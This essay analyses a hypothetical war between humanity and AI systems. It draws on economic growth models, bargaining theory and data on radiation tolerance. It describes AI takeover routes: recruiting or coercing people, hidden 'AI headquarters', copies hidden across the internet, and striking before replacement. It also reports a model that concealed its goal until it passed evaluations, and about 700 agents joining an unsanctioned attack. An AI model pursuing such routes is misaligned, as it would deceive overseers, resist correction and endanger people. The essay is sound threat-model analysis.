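Suppose, in a version with one product, that an automated complex has 100 machines. Each year it makes 80 more after covering its own materials and power, and 10 wear out. If every new machine starts work immediately, the complex grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.7 years, or about one year. Today's economy doesn't grow like this because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they make.

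Binder finds that the growth rate would hardly change even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they make up a small share of total output. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories lengthens the economy's doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

The first years would be slower. Binder's model of the transition starts from an economy with few robots and too few machine tools to make more. In the model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Binder expects these robots to include robotic arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases, so his figure can't be compared directly with the market forecasts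 for humanoids.

Binder concludes that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, and that a two-year head start would mean four times the production. This gives the advantage to whoever controls the factories, and people would control most of them at the start of a war with machines. Suppose the machine side began with 1 per cent of the world's industrial capacity and doubled it every year while the human side's stayed constant. It would need almost seven years to catch up, or about thirteen if it doubled every two years. Its factories would be visible and vulnerable for much of that time.

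War would also slow the doubling, because destroying a machine has the same effect on growth as wearing it out. In the one-product example, the complex would stop growing if an enemy destroyed machines at a continuous rate of 70% a year, which would halve the stock in a year without new production. That is a heavy rate of loss, but the loss of a few crucial plants could matter more than the average rate, because a robot factory without bearings or chips produces nothing, even if every other factory is intact.

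Binder argues that a few jobs robots can't do would only delay growth. If people still had to handle one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. That works in peacetime, when the workers are willing, but in a war against people, the human side could withhold the labor that the remaining tasks require.

Binder discusses his work in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a 2026 podcast episode by Moorhouse. A forum user who reposted the episode objected that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection seems right, because the tables show what robots could achieve if they did every job as well as people, but can't show when they will be able to.

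### Whether machines could keep going without people

Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. To keep running, the AIs would have to maintain their power stations and data centers. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centers to hold them. Cotra thinks such a population might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

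The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it will happen within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today because the AI controlling them is poor, in which case better AI would quickly make existing hardware useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force it needs, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week and has to go back to the factory. When he saw sidewalk delivery robots six years earlier, they worked well and seemed ready to spread everywhere, but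 they still aren't common, perhaps because repairs need people and profits are small.

Lee also doubts that the machines would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their equipment and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs, and nobody has written all of this down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because it would be profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. Her reply is convincing for chip plants, where demand is high and firms want to expand, but less so for the thousands of small suppliers of items such as valves and solvents, which nobody has as much reason to automate.

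In a war, how many people the machines still need may matter more than when they will need none. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. She wonders whether a civilisation of AIs could one day manage with a few thousand, perhaps unskilled workers who wear head cameras and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the work is spread over so many places. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be there when the robot gets stuck.

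AI's demand for electricity adds to this dependence. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use. A machine side could save power by running fewer copies, and it could fight for a while on stored fuel and spare parts. After that, without people, its equipment would wear out even if it lost no battles. Today the human side would therefore probably win a long war, unless many people kept working for the machines.

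### The human side's own limits

Children born during a five-year war would be too young to fight in it, so the human side would have to rely on the people it already has. In the short run, that is an enormous reserve. One per cent of Karnofsky's 5 billion people of working age would be an army of 50 million. Even if every robot kept working, humanoid production that started at 60,000 a year and doubled annually would not reach a total of 50 million until the tenth year. At a constant 1 million a year, it would take 50 years.

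Not everyone can fight, however, because some people have to grow food, drive it to the front and repair the trucks. Soldiers need food and clean water every day and, unlike robots, can't be put in storage between campaigns. Each recruit has to learn separately, whereas new software for one robot will run on all the others with the same design. Governments also have to persuade or compel people to serve. A machine side might not have this problem if its copies all agree to fight.

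In a war lasting months, people would have far more bodies than the machines, which could use only the hardware that existed when the war began. Over a decade or more, a machine side that could protect and expand its factories would replace its losses, while people could not replace theirs. The human side therefore has a reason to act early, and the machine side has a reason to delay.

### Recruiting people

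Karnofsky expects AIs to get around their lack of bodies partly by recruiting people. The AIs could deceive or threaten them, or sincerely tell them that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better. The recruits would rent servers and buy property for what he calls an "AI headquarters", where AIs could run safely and build military equipment. Since a person would legally own the site, the authorities might struggle to recognise the danger. AIs might also make a deal with a government, or appear to work for a company while using its servers for themselves.

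Five companies held about 71 per cent of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a handful of boards and governments could switch off most of the machine population's servers if they recognised the threat and agreed to act. Karnofsky accepts that the AIs would need protected sites for this reason, and he thinks a modest amount of property could hold a huge population. But hundreds of millions of copies would need many gigawatts, and a site that uses as much electricity as a large city is hard to hide. A hidden headquarters could more plausibly hold thousands or millions of copies.

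Many of the people the machines need wouldn't have to be recruited. An engineer who keeps a power station running for homes and hospitals also keeps the nearby data centre running. Attacks on power grids could hurt both sides, since people who cut the power to stop the AIs may also cut their own supply.

Human helpers would also restrict the machine side, because they could change their minds and would still need food, water and clean air. A machine side that relied on a million of them couldn't poison the area where they lived. In the debate with Lee, Cotra observes that the danger changes once the machines need only thousands or hundreds of helpers, because coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough.

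### Whether the machines would act together

The totals so far combine all AIs, which might not be on the same side. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Google, Meta and many other owners had the rest. AIs run by different owners might restrain each other, and people could use loyal ones to fight rebellious ones. One of Čapek's factory managers had a similar hope for his national Robots.

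Karnofsky answers that ownership won't matter if the AIs cooperate against people. He says little about how they would cooperate, except that they could open accounts and email each other. He also doubts that warning signs would help much, because in civil wars and revolutions people often start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

The reply is correct if its condition holds, but the argument depends mostly on that condition. Two AIs that both disagree with people may also disagree with each other, and each would have to worry about what the other would do after they won. An AI that reported a planned revolt might get a better deal from people than from the rebels. Copies of a single model are more likely to have the same goals and may predict each other more easily. A revolt by one company's AI is therefore easier to imagine than a revolt by all AIs, but it would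 start with only a fraction of the world's chips.

In July 2026, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another joined an unsanctioned attack on an outside company's computers. This shows that large numbers of AI agents can communicate and act together without permission, but not that they shared a lasting goal or wanted to harm people. All the agents came from one developer, and about 500 of them didn't join. Those that did join didn't have to keep cooperating while an enemy was destroying their hardware.

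The critical reply to Karnofsky argues that he leaves out geopolitics. In its scenario, the United States and China compete for chips, raw materials and territory in the years before 2036, each afraid that the other will develop human-level AI first. The winner might have the technology to itself for only six months to two years. Under that pressure, a government might use its AIs to operate drones, run mines and watch its population rather than to do the scientific research Karnofsky has in mind. The reply also argues that nobody is likely to find useful work for hundreds of millions of new employees within a year. Even a thousand office workers need managers and job descriptions, while a million drones watching over a city might be easier to organise.

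This makes the peaceful build-up in Karnofsky's story less likely, but it doesn't weaken the machines in every respect. AIs that two rival armies have trained to fight each other may be slow to cooperate, but they would already control weapons. They might also sit in fortified sites with their own power supply, which they could use as headquarters if they turned against their owners. The rivalry could also destroy much of the hardware before then. The reply points out that a government expecting its rival to reach human-level AI first would have a reason to attack the rival's facilities while it still could.

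## Whether the two sides would fight or strike a deal

A side that would probably win a war can still do better by not fighting, because war destroys part of what the winner collects. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon built a model of war on this observation. Goldstein applies it to people and machines of roughly human ability, and argues that they would lack several of the things that usually keep enemies at peace.

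### What each side would accept

Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything except a share d, which the war destroys. On average, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A will therefore accept any share above p(1 − d). B will accept any deal that gives A less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Let people be A and machines B. If they have equal chances and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, and both prefer any deal that gives people between 0.4 and 0.6. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use the same figures. (The preprint of Goldstein's article gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d). This looks like a slip, since that is B's own share, and in this example it would shrink the range to a single point.)

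Whatever each side's odds of winning, the range of deals that both would prefer to war is as wide as d, the amount the war would destroy. A stronger side can demand more, but its strength alone gives it no reason to fight. A more destructive war widens this range, so two sides with nuclear weapons should find it easier to agree than two sides with rifles, if nothing else prevents a deal.

A side prefers war to the present arrangement if p(1 − d) is more than it has now. Under current law an AI system is property and owns nothing. If its present share were zero, any chance of victory would be an improvement. Its share is probably higher than that, because an AI that people leave running may achieve some of its goals without owning anything. According to The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?*, Goldstein expects war to become rational for machines once they control enough resources that their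 chance of success outweighs the advantage people gain from having designed them to be shut down.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose war would destroy a share d = 0.2 of what is at stake. People put their own chance of winning at 0.7, while the machines put people's chance at 0.4. People won't accept less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the machines won't concede more than 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. No division satisfies both sides, even though both would lose by fighting. No deal is possible when people's estimate of their own chance exceeds the machines' estimate of it by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here. If both sides are pessimistic about winning, their disagreement makes a deal easier.

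When war would destroy half the pot, the threshold rises to 1, so no disagreement about the winner could rule out a deal as long as both sides agreed on how destructive the war would be. A shared fear of nuclear weapons could therefore make a deal possible even if the two sides knew little about who would win.

Goldstein thinks people and machines would be unusually bad at judging each other's strength. Nobody can work out an AI's chance of winning a war from its test scores. Its developers can't tell from the trained network how it will carry out a task, and it may behave differently outside the conditions they tested. Human rivals have often fought over the same territory before, but people and machines would have no earlier war to learn from. Goldstein also expects unfamiliar weapons and battles over information instead of land. This reason is weaker when both sides have the same weapons,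 because both know what those weapons can do, though they would still have to guess how well an army of robots maintains its equipment.

Both sides could find the military balance hard to estimate without disagreeing about it, since they could be equally unsure. Goldstein argues that they may disagree because machines may analyse evidence in their own way and people may be overconfident. Many people might assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put their own chance of victory at 1. They would then demand at least 0.8 of the pot, and the machines would agree only if they also thought people had at least a 0.75 chance of winning. Overconfidence is the more convincing reason, because people are not used to bargaining with something they own. The first reason is weaker because AI models learn largely from human writing and may judge a military balance much as human analysts do.

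Each side also gains by looking stronger than it is. Machines that had found a way into an army's radio network couldn't prove it without giving the army a chance to fix the weakness. An honest claim would look much like a bluff, and the army might ignore both.

Goldstein's remedies are wargames, research into the inner workings of AI systems, better tests of the abilities that matter in war, and AIs that reason about evidence as people do. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs a broad right to privacy, because secrecy makes their abilities harder to estimate. However, an AI may not cooperate with a test that determines how much it gets in a deal. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately built a misaligned version of its model Claude, and the model decided to hide its real goal until it had passed every evaluation. Tests of physical output would be harder to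 fake, since inspectors can count robots and watch them drive.

### When one side expects to grow stronger

War can also break out when both sides know the odds, if the odds are about to change. Suppose people have a 0.7 chance of winning now but only a 0.3 chance after one round of peace. Each round has a pot worth 1. Whoever wins a war keeps all the later pots too, each reduced by a fifth.

If there are two rounds, attacking at once is worth 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12 to people. The most the machines can offer in round one is the whole pot of 1. After the shift, they need to offer only what war would then be worth to people, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Peace therefore gives people up to 1.24, so a deal is possible. With three rounds, people attack in round one because attacking is worth 1.68, while peace gives them at most 1 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 1.48.

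Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 0.6 in each of the three rounds. People would get 1.8 instead of 1.68, and the machines would get 1.2 instead of the 0.72 they can expect from war. But in round two, nothing would stop the machines from cutting people's share to 0.24. People can foresee this, so they can't accept a promise of 0.6 in every round. This is a commitment problem, and better information wouldn't solve it.

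The figure of 0.24 is based on the assumption that the machines keep the entire benefit of avoiding war once they are stronger. If people could still get the top of the new range, 0.44, peace would be possible over four rounds but not over five.

The speed of the shift matters too. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational opponents may still be able to avoid war if power shifts continuously. Suppose there are five rounds, and the human chance falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in equal steps:

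| Round | Human chance of winning | Value to people of attacking now | What people must receive this round to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.80 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.92 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The machines can make every payment, because none exceeds the pot of 1, and they end up with 2.2 instead of the 1.2 they could expect by fighting in round one. If the human chance of winning fell to the same final level of 0.3 immediately after round one, instead of gradually, people could get at most 1.96 by waiting and would attack.

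Goldstein expects a machine side's power to grow fast and perhaps in jumps. AI models have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AIs may increasingly improve other AIs. In a war with equal weapons, much of the machines' growth would have to come from robot factories, which take time to build and can be seen by people. That kind of growth is more like the case in the table, while a software update that made every existing robot a better soldier overnight would be more like the sudden fall.

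Some scholars think the First World War began because Germany wanted to stop Russia from catching up. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in a single air raid to prevent Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. A preventive strike on a robot factory might also stop short of war if the machines had little to strike back with. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Goldstein follows here, argues that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the rising side is unlikely to overtake the leader.

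The rising side may also attack first if it expects a preventive strike. An existing AI has a further reason to hurry. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company would much rather own an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 80 per cent than one whose goals overlap by 40 per cent, so the AI with the 40 per cent overlap can expect the company to replace it. Machines in general may be growing stronger while that AI has only months left to act, so both it and its owners would have a reason to strike early.

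Some deals would be especially hard to reach because they would themselves shift power. Goldstein compares them to a bargain over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive military advantage. Machines that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people would become a little weaker if they let machines improve themselves a little. Chip plants and robot factories would pose a similar problem, because the side that controlled them could use them to demand more.

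To prevent sudden shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. In the five-round example, slowing the shift is enough to keep the peace. But rival states and companies would have to observe the limit, and each would worry that another was secretly exceeding it. The machines might also see the limit as a demand that they stay weak permanently, and would need something in return for accepting it.

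### Limits that both sides would recognise

Fighting doesn't have to become a war of extermination. In Korea, China and the United States fought each other without attacking each other's home territory. Goldstein represents the choice between total and limited war with these payoffs, in which the first number in each cell belongs to people and the second to machines:

| | Machines fight a total war | Machines fight a limited war |
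|---|---|---|
| **People fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **People fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often reach this confidence without negotiating, using focal points. If several players must silently pick the same positive number to win a prize, they tend to pick 1. A shoreline, a national border, or the difference between nuclear weapons and ordinary explosives can work the same way in war, because each side notices the boundary and expects the other to notice it. A line halfway across a plain would be much harder to hold, since an army that had crossed it by one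 kilometre could easily cross it by two.

Schelling thought it important that a limit apply to both sides, so that if one broke it, the other could respond in kind. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed aiming at an enemy's military forces instead of its civilians, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. A machine side might have no cities and no civilians, since any AI could join the fighting. People would then have nothing equivalent to spare in return for their children's safety. A ban on biological weapons would also be one-sided if those weapons harmed only people.

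Goldstein concludes that a war between people and machines may drift towards total war. His argument about familiar limits is good, but the two sides could find others. Both need electricity, so both would have a reason to leave power stations alone, and each could respond to an attack on one by attacking another. Goldstein also revives an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955, a "price list" that matches each possible attack to a penalty. If the machines destroyed a human city, for example, people might destroy a particular cluster of computers. The two losses needn't be alike, as long as both sides know the penalty and expect the other to impose it.

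He also suggests keeping civilian AIs clearly separate from military ones, and giving AIs physical bodies so that they have something to lose. The separation might be practical in a factory or hospital, but it would fail if a hospital's AI could download military software in a few minutes.

### What each side could threaten

Nuclear deterrence between states depends on threats against cities and governments. Machines can keep backup copies of their software, so threatening individual robots would deter a machine side much less than threatening soldiers deters a government that has to answer to the soldiers' families.

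A backup is useless, though, until someone loads it onto working chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If a war destroyed its computers and left it in storage for ten years, it would lose ten years of discoveries even though every copy survived. People could deter such an AI by threatening to destroy chips, power stations and the factories that make replacements. The threat would be weaker against an AI that could achieve its goal equally well a century later, and perhaps useless against one that wanted only to end human control.

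Backups would also change the terms of a deal. Goldstein's model assumes that war destroys the same share for both sides. If people lost a fifth of what they won and machines lost nothing, people would still accept 0.4 at even odds, but the machines would concede at most 0.5 instead of 0.6. The range of possible deals would be half as wide, and people would have lost the half that favoured them. Backups would also make total war less damaging to the machines. If they could expect 0.25 from it instead of 0.1, they would need to be more than 71 per cent confident of human restraint before holding back themselves.

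People also have to make a threat believable. Goldstein points out that data centres may be located inside cities. A government that fired a nuclear missile at such a data centre would kill its own citizens, and the machines would know how reluctant it was to do so. But the machines would lose their own computers if they destroyed the city. While most of their hardware was spread among cities, both sides would have a selfish reason not to use nuclear weapons there.

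If the machines moved their hardware to remote sites, this restraint would weaken on both sides. The machines could bomb cities without losing computers, and people could bomb the sites without killing civilians. The situation would then resemble nuclear deterrence between two states, and it would depend on whether each side could strike back after being attacked. People already have missile submarines for this, although the crews must be able to receive an order and trust that it is genuine. If the machines hid copies of themselves across the internet, the copies would be hard to destroy, but they could strike back only if some of them controlled weapons.

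This complicates Goldstein's proposal to give AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica. The border would be an obvious focal point, and fighting might stay close to it. But machines could build factories in the territory without human neighbours or inspectors, so handing it over could shift power in the way that makes other deals unstable. The machines might also refuse the territory because moving there could weaken them. In Antarctica they would be an easy target, and they would depend on people for nearly everything that arrived by ship.

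Machines could easily threaten people, because people can't be restored from backups. However, a threat deters only if the other side expects to be better off complying. People who believed the machines would kill them anyway would have no reason to hold back. Salib and Goldstein think AIs are already in this position. If people will shut down a misaligned AI whatever it does, the threat of punishment won't deter it from violence.

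People could also try to make victory less valuable to the machines. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs after a successful takeover. The name comes from a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. If a dead hand raised the share of resources destroyed from 0.2 to 0.5, a machine side with even odds of winning could expect 0.25 of the total from war instead of 0.4. However, a false alarm could set off the device in peacetime, and the machines would have a strong reason to disable it before they attacked.

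### Trade and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs something to lose. They start from the situation under current law, in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack here means trying to disempower the other side permanently, for example by shutting down an AI or by taking control away from people. The first number in each cell is the machines' payoff:

| | People attack | People ignore |
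|---|---|---|
| **Machines attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Machines ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape than a stag hunt because trust doesn't help. Even if the machines were certain that people would leave them alone, they would still gain by attacking. The numbers are only illustrations, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other versions of the game are possible. Their version assumes that attacking has the advantage over defending.

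An obvious remedy is a legal right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make an AI work for them, but the right would raise its payoff for obeying from 0 to, say, 1,500, leaving people with 3,500. The AI would then do better to obey than to attack, and people would do better to exploit it than to leave it alone. But the arrangement is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it obedient. They would then have at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, so no amount would work for both sides. The right itself would also only reduce people's payoff, and the AI might expect them to withdraw it once they felt safe enough.

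Salib and Goldstein prefer giving machines the same rights as corporations to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for the formula of a new vaccine. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

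The two sides would then be in a stag hunt, in which peace is possible but mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and expect the large gains from trade to favour peace. Whether trade favours peace depends on how large the gains are. If trade will bring each side 10,000 in total, cooperating is the better choice as long as the other side is at least 17 per cent likely to cooperate. If trade will bring only 5,001, that likelihood would have to be 99.9 per cent.

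The calculation also leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, less than the 5,000 prize for attacking. A small chance that the other side will attack before the next trade has the same effect as a discount. The condition might be easy to meet with millions of trades a day, but it might not be in a tense year when either side could attack at any moment. The game also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, although there would be more to gain from attacking a side that had grown rich through trade.

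Evidence from human conflicts gives some support to the idea that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies link trade with peace as find the opposite. In all these cases, though, both sides were human and needed much the same things.

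People can trade with machines only if they have something to sell, which could be their labour even if machines were better at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she would otherwise lose $500 of legal work. An AI that is short of chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for something more valuable. If the AI is short of energy instead, the argument fails, since people use energy too. The AI would do better to take the power stations and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

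Machines now need people for far more than looking after servers, so they have good reason to trade. As robots learn to do that work, people will have less to offer, and the machines will be stronger. Trade is therefore better protection now than it would be after a long build-up.

Legal rights would also make punishment possible, because a court could fine an AI that owns property if it committed fraud or bought weapons. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous to people. They would also refuse AIs any right to copy or improve themselves freely, because a sudden increase in numbers or ability could upset the balance the peace depends on. But copying and self-improvement are among the things an ambitious AI would want most, and people would have to be able to detect both.

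### What a peaceful deal could cost people

A deal that prevents war can still be very bad for people. If both sides agree that people have a 10 per cent chance of winning and that war would destroy a fifth of the pot, any deal in the bargaining range gives people between 8 and 28 per cent of the pot, and the machines get the rest without fighting. Better measurement of AI abilities would make a deal easier to reach but not fairer, and people would have to concede more if they learned that they were weaker than they had thought.

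Some of the remedies also work against each other. Goldstein suggests giving AIs varied designs and attaching them to particular nations, so that they find it harder to combine against people. If this succeeds, no single party can sign a peace deal on behalf of all machines, and a group that keeps its promises can't stop another group from attacking. A unified machine side would be easier to negotiate with, but more dangerous if negotiations failed.

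Another of his proposals relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. AIs could become citizens of existing democracies or form their own democratic state. But giving each citizen one vote means little if an AI can make a million copies of itself before an election. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether political rights would make people safer.

Goldstein's model also assumes that both sides act rationally. He regards this as a strict test, since war remains possible even when nobody makes a mistake. Real governments do make mistakes, and machines that decide in a fraction of a second could rush people into them. Leaders may also have private reasons to fight. Some scholars think Argentina started the Falklands War of 1982 to distract from domestic problems, and Goldstein worries that politicians could blame AIs for unemployment and attack them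 for similar reasons. The machine side might not be rational either. People could not bargain with a faulty control system that was unable to weigh an offer.

The model is of little help once one side is far stronger than the other. If people had a 1 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the pot, any deal would give them between about 1 and 2 per cent. Salib and Goldstein accept that the legal rights they propose for AIs would make no difference to an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses and had no use for human labour.

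## How the same weapons affect people and machines

A threat of retaliation works only if the weapon would do real damage to the other side. Bullets damage both people and robots, but nerve gas has almost no effect on a robot, and an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) does not injure a person. The table shows the direct effects of seven weapons on people, robots, data centres and the power grid.

| Weapon | People | Robots | Data centres | Power grid |
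|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets and fragments | Yes | Yes, but a workshop can replace parts | Yes | Yes, especially transformers |
| Blast and heat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear radiation | Yes, at a few gray | Only at much higher doses | Computing errors first, damage later | Hardly, but it keeps repair crews away |
| EMP | No | Possibly, depending on design | Yes, mainly through cables | Yes, mainly through long lines |
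| Chemical agents | Yes | Hardly, apart from corrosion | Only through the staff | Only through the staff |
| Disease | Yes | No | Only through the staff | Only through the staff |
| Radio jamming | No, but it cuts their radios | Yes, if they need a radio link | Hardly, if cables connect them | Hardly |

### Bullets, blast and heat

A bullet that cuts an artery in the thigh can kill a soldier in minutes, while the same bullet might only disable one of a robot's legs. A workshop can replace that leg with one from another robot. Without a workshop the damage is permanent, whereas many human wounds heal. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, need a clear view, so a few small fragments can blind a robot whose motors and computer still work.

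Blast injures people partly by damaging air-filled organs such as the lungs and ears. A robot has no such organs, but a strong blast can still throw it against a wall and break its joints. Many ordinary chips can run at 70 to 85°C, which no person could stand for long. However, a robot's motors and computer add heat, and a damaged lithium battery can catch fire. A robot's toughness could decide a close battle, but a direct hit from a shell would destroy a person or a robot.

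Data centres and substations are easier targets because they can't take cover. In 2013, rifle fire damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California.

### Nuclear radiation

Radiation harms both people and machines, but at very different doses. Doses are measured in grays (Gy), and 1 Gy is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of material. According to *Health implications of radiological terrorism*, a whole-body dose of about 3.5 Gy kills half of people within 60 days if they get no treatment. Intensive care raises that dose to 5 or 6 Gy. *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects* of radiation gives a range of 2.5 to 5 Gy without good care, and says more than 15 Gy is certain to kill within five days. *Radiation emergency preparedness in the middle east* estimates that people outdoors and in direct line of sight within about 1.5 km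 of a 10-kiloton nuclear explosion would receive 3 to 6 Gy.

Ordinary electronics begin to have trouble at about 20 Gy, and some parts still work after more than 1,000 Gy:

| Target | Dose in gray | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| People without treatment | 3.5 | Half die within 60 days |
| Google AI chip | 20 | Memory becomes irregular; no permanent failure up to 150 |
| Robot cameras and lidar | 120 | Failure becomes likely |
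| Industrial robot arm | 165 | A joint sensor fails permanently |
| Ordinary small electronic parts | 400 to more than 1,000 | One part stops at 400; others still work at 1,000 |
| Hardened detector chips | 5 to 10 million | Design goal or requirement |

The figure for the arm comes from *Radiation Tolerance Testing Methodology of Robotic Manipulator Prior to Nuclear Waste Handling* (Zhang, Hutson and colleagues, 2020), which tested one standard KUKA industrial arm in front of a cobalt-60 source. The arm repeated the same movement for hours before a final test at rest. After 16.8 hours of exposure, the sensor that measured the angle of the last joint broke. The other joints had received only 7 to 34 Gy. The control box stood behind a concrete wall, so the test doesn't show how much radiation the arm's computer can withstand. The arm's safety software stopped all movement once the sensor failed,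 which is sensible in a factory, but a combat robot could perhaps keep using its other six joints.

*Radiation hardness study for the COMET Phase-I electronics* (2019) tested the small parts to find components that a particle-physics experiment could use. Sensors fail in different ways. In tests described in Vanderbilt School of Engineering's *After Fukushima, Vanderbilt researchers study radiation’s effects on robots* (2014), an infrared range finder became unreliable, while a laser one gave normal readings until it suddenly failed at a low dose. A robot might therefore lose a sensor without warning.

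Irradiated AI chips make errors long before they fail. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a test in which Google put one of its AI chips and the chip's host server in a proton beam. The chip made an undetected error about once every 0.17 Gy, and the server's processor and memory each caused a crash about once every 4 to 4.5 Gy. At those rates, a system that absorbed 3.5 Gy would make about 20 undetected errors and crash once or twice, but it could restart. These errors come from single fast particles, such as protons or the neutrons from a nuclear explosion. Fallout emits mainly gamma and beta rays, which tend to wear chips out gradually.

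Fallout would therefore favour robots. Its dose rate falls roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the rate in some place is 10 Gy an hour one hour after the explosion, a person who arrives then will receive 3.5 Gy in about 26 minutes. A robot that arrives at the same time and never leaves will receive about 50 Gy in total, less than half the dose at which its cameras are likely to fail. Machines could hold such ground in the first days, when people would have to leave or stay in shelters. After two weeks the rate would be about a thousandth of its one-hour value, and people could return for short periods.

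Hardening can greatly increase the radiation dose a chip can withstand. *Radiation-induced Effects on Data Integrity and Link Stability* (Vogt, 2019) describes a prototype chip for the Large Hadron Collider with a design goal of 5 million Gy. A later chip from the same programme must withstand up to 10 million Gy. *Dose rate dependence of TID damage to 65 nm CMOS transistors* (Bortoletto, Dimitrievska and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same dose did two to three times more damage to the later chip when delivered 200 times more slowly. A quick laboratory test can therefore overestimate how well a chip would withstand months in fallout. These chips read signals from particle detectors and don't run AI models.

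### How robots fared at Fukushima

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan has given robots their longest test in high radiation. Reports from the plant mostly use sieverts (Sv), which weight a dose by the harm it does to living tissue. For gamma rays, 1 Sv is about 1 Gy.

*Radiation Tolerance of Robots* (Kawatsuma, 2016) recounts that after the Fukushima accident the Japan Atomic Energy Agency had to rely on radiation tolerance data from the 1980s and 1990s. The agency estimated that processors and camera chips could take about 50 Sv. After tests, it set a limit of about 150 Sv for Quince, a tracked rescue robot. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a snagged communications cable, rather than radiation, stranded the first Quince on the third floor of a reactor building in October 2011.

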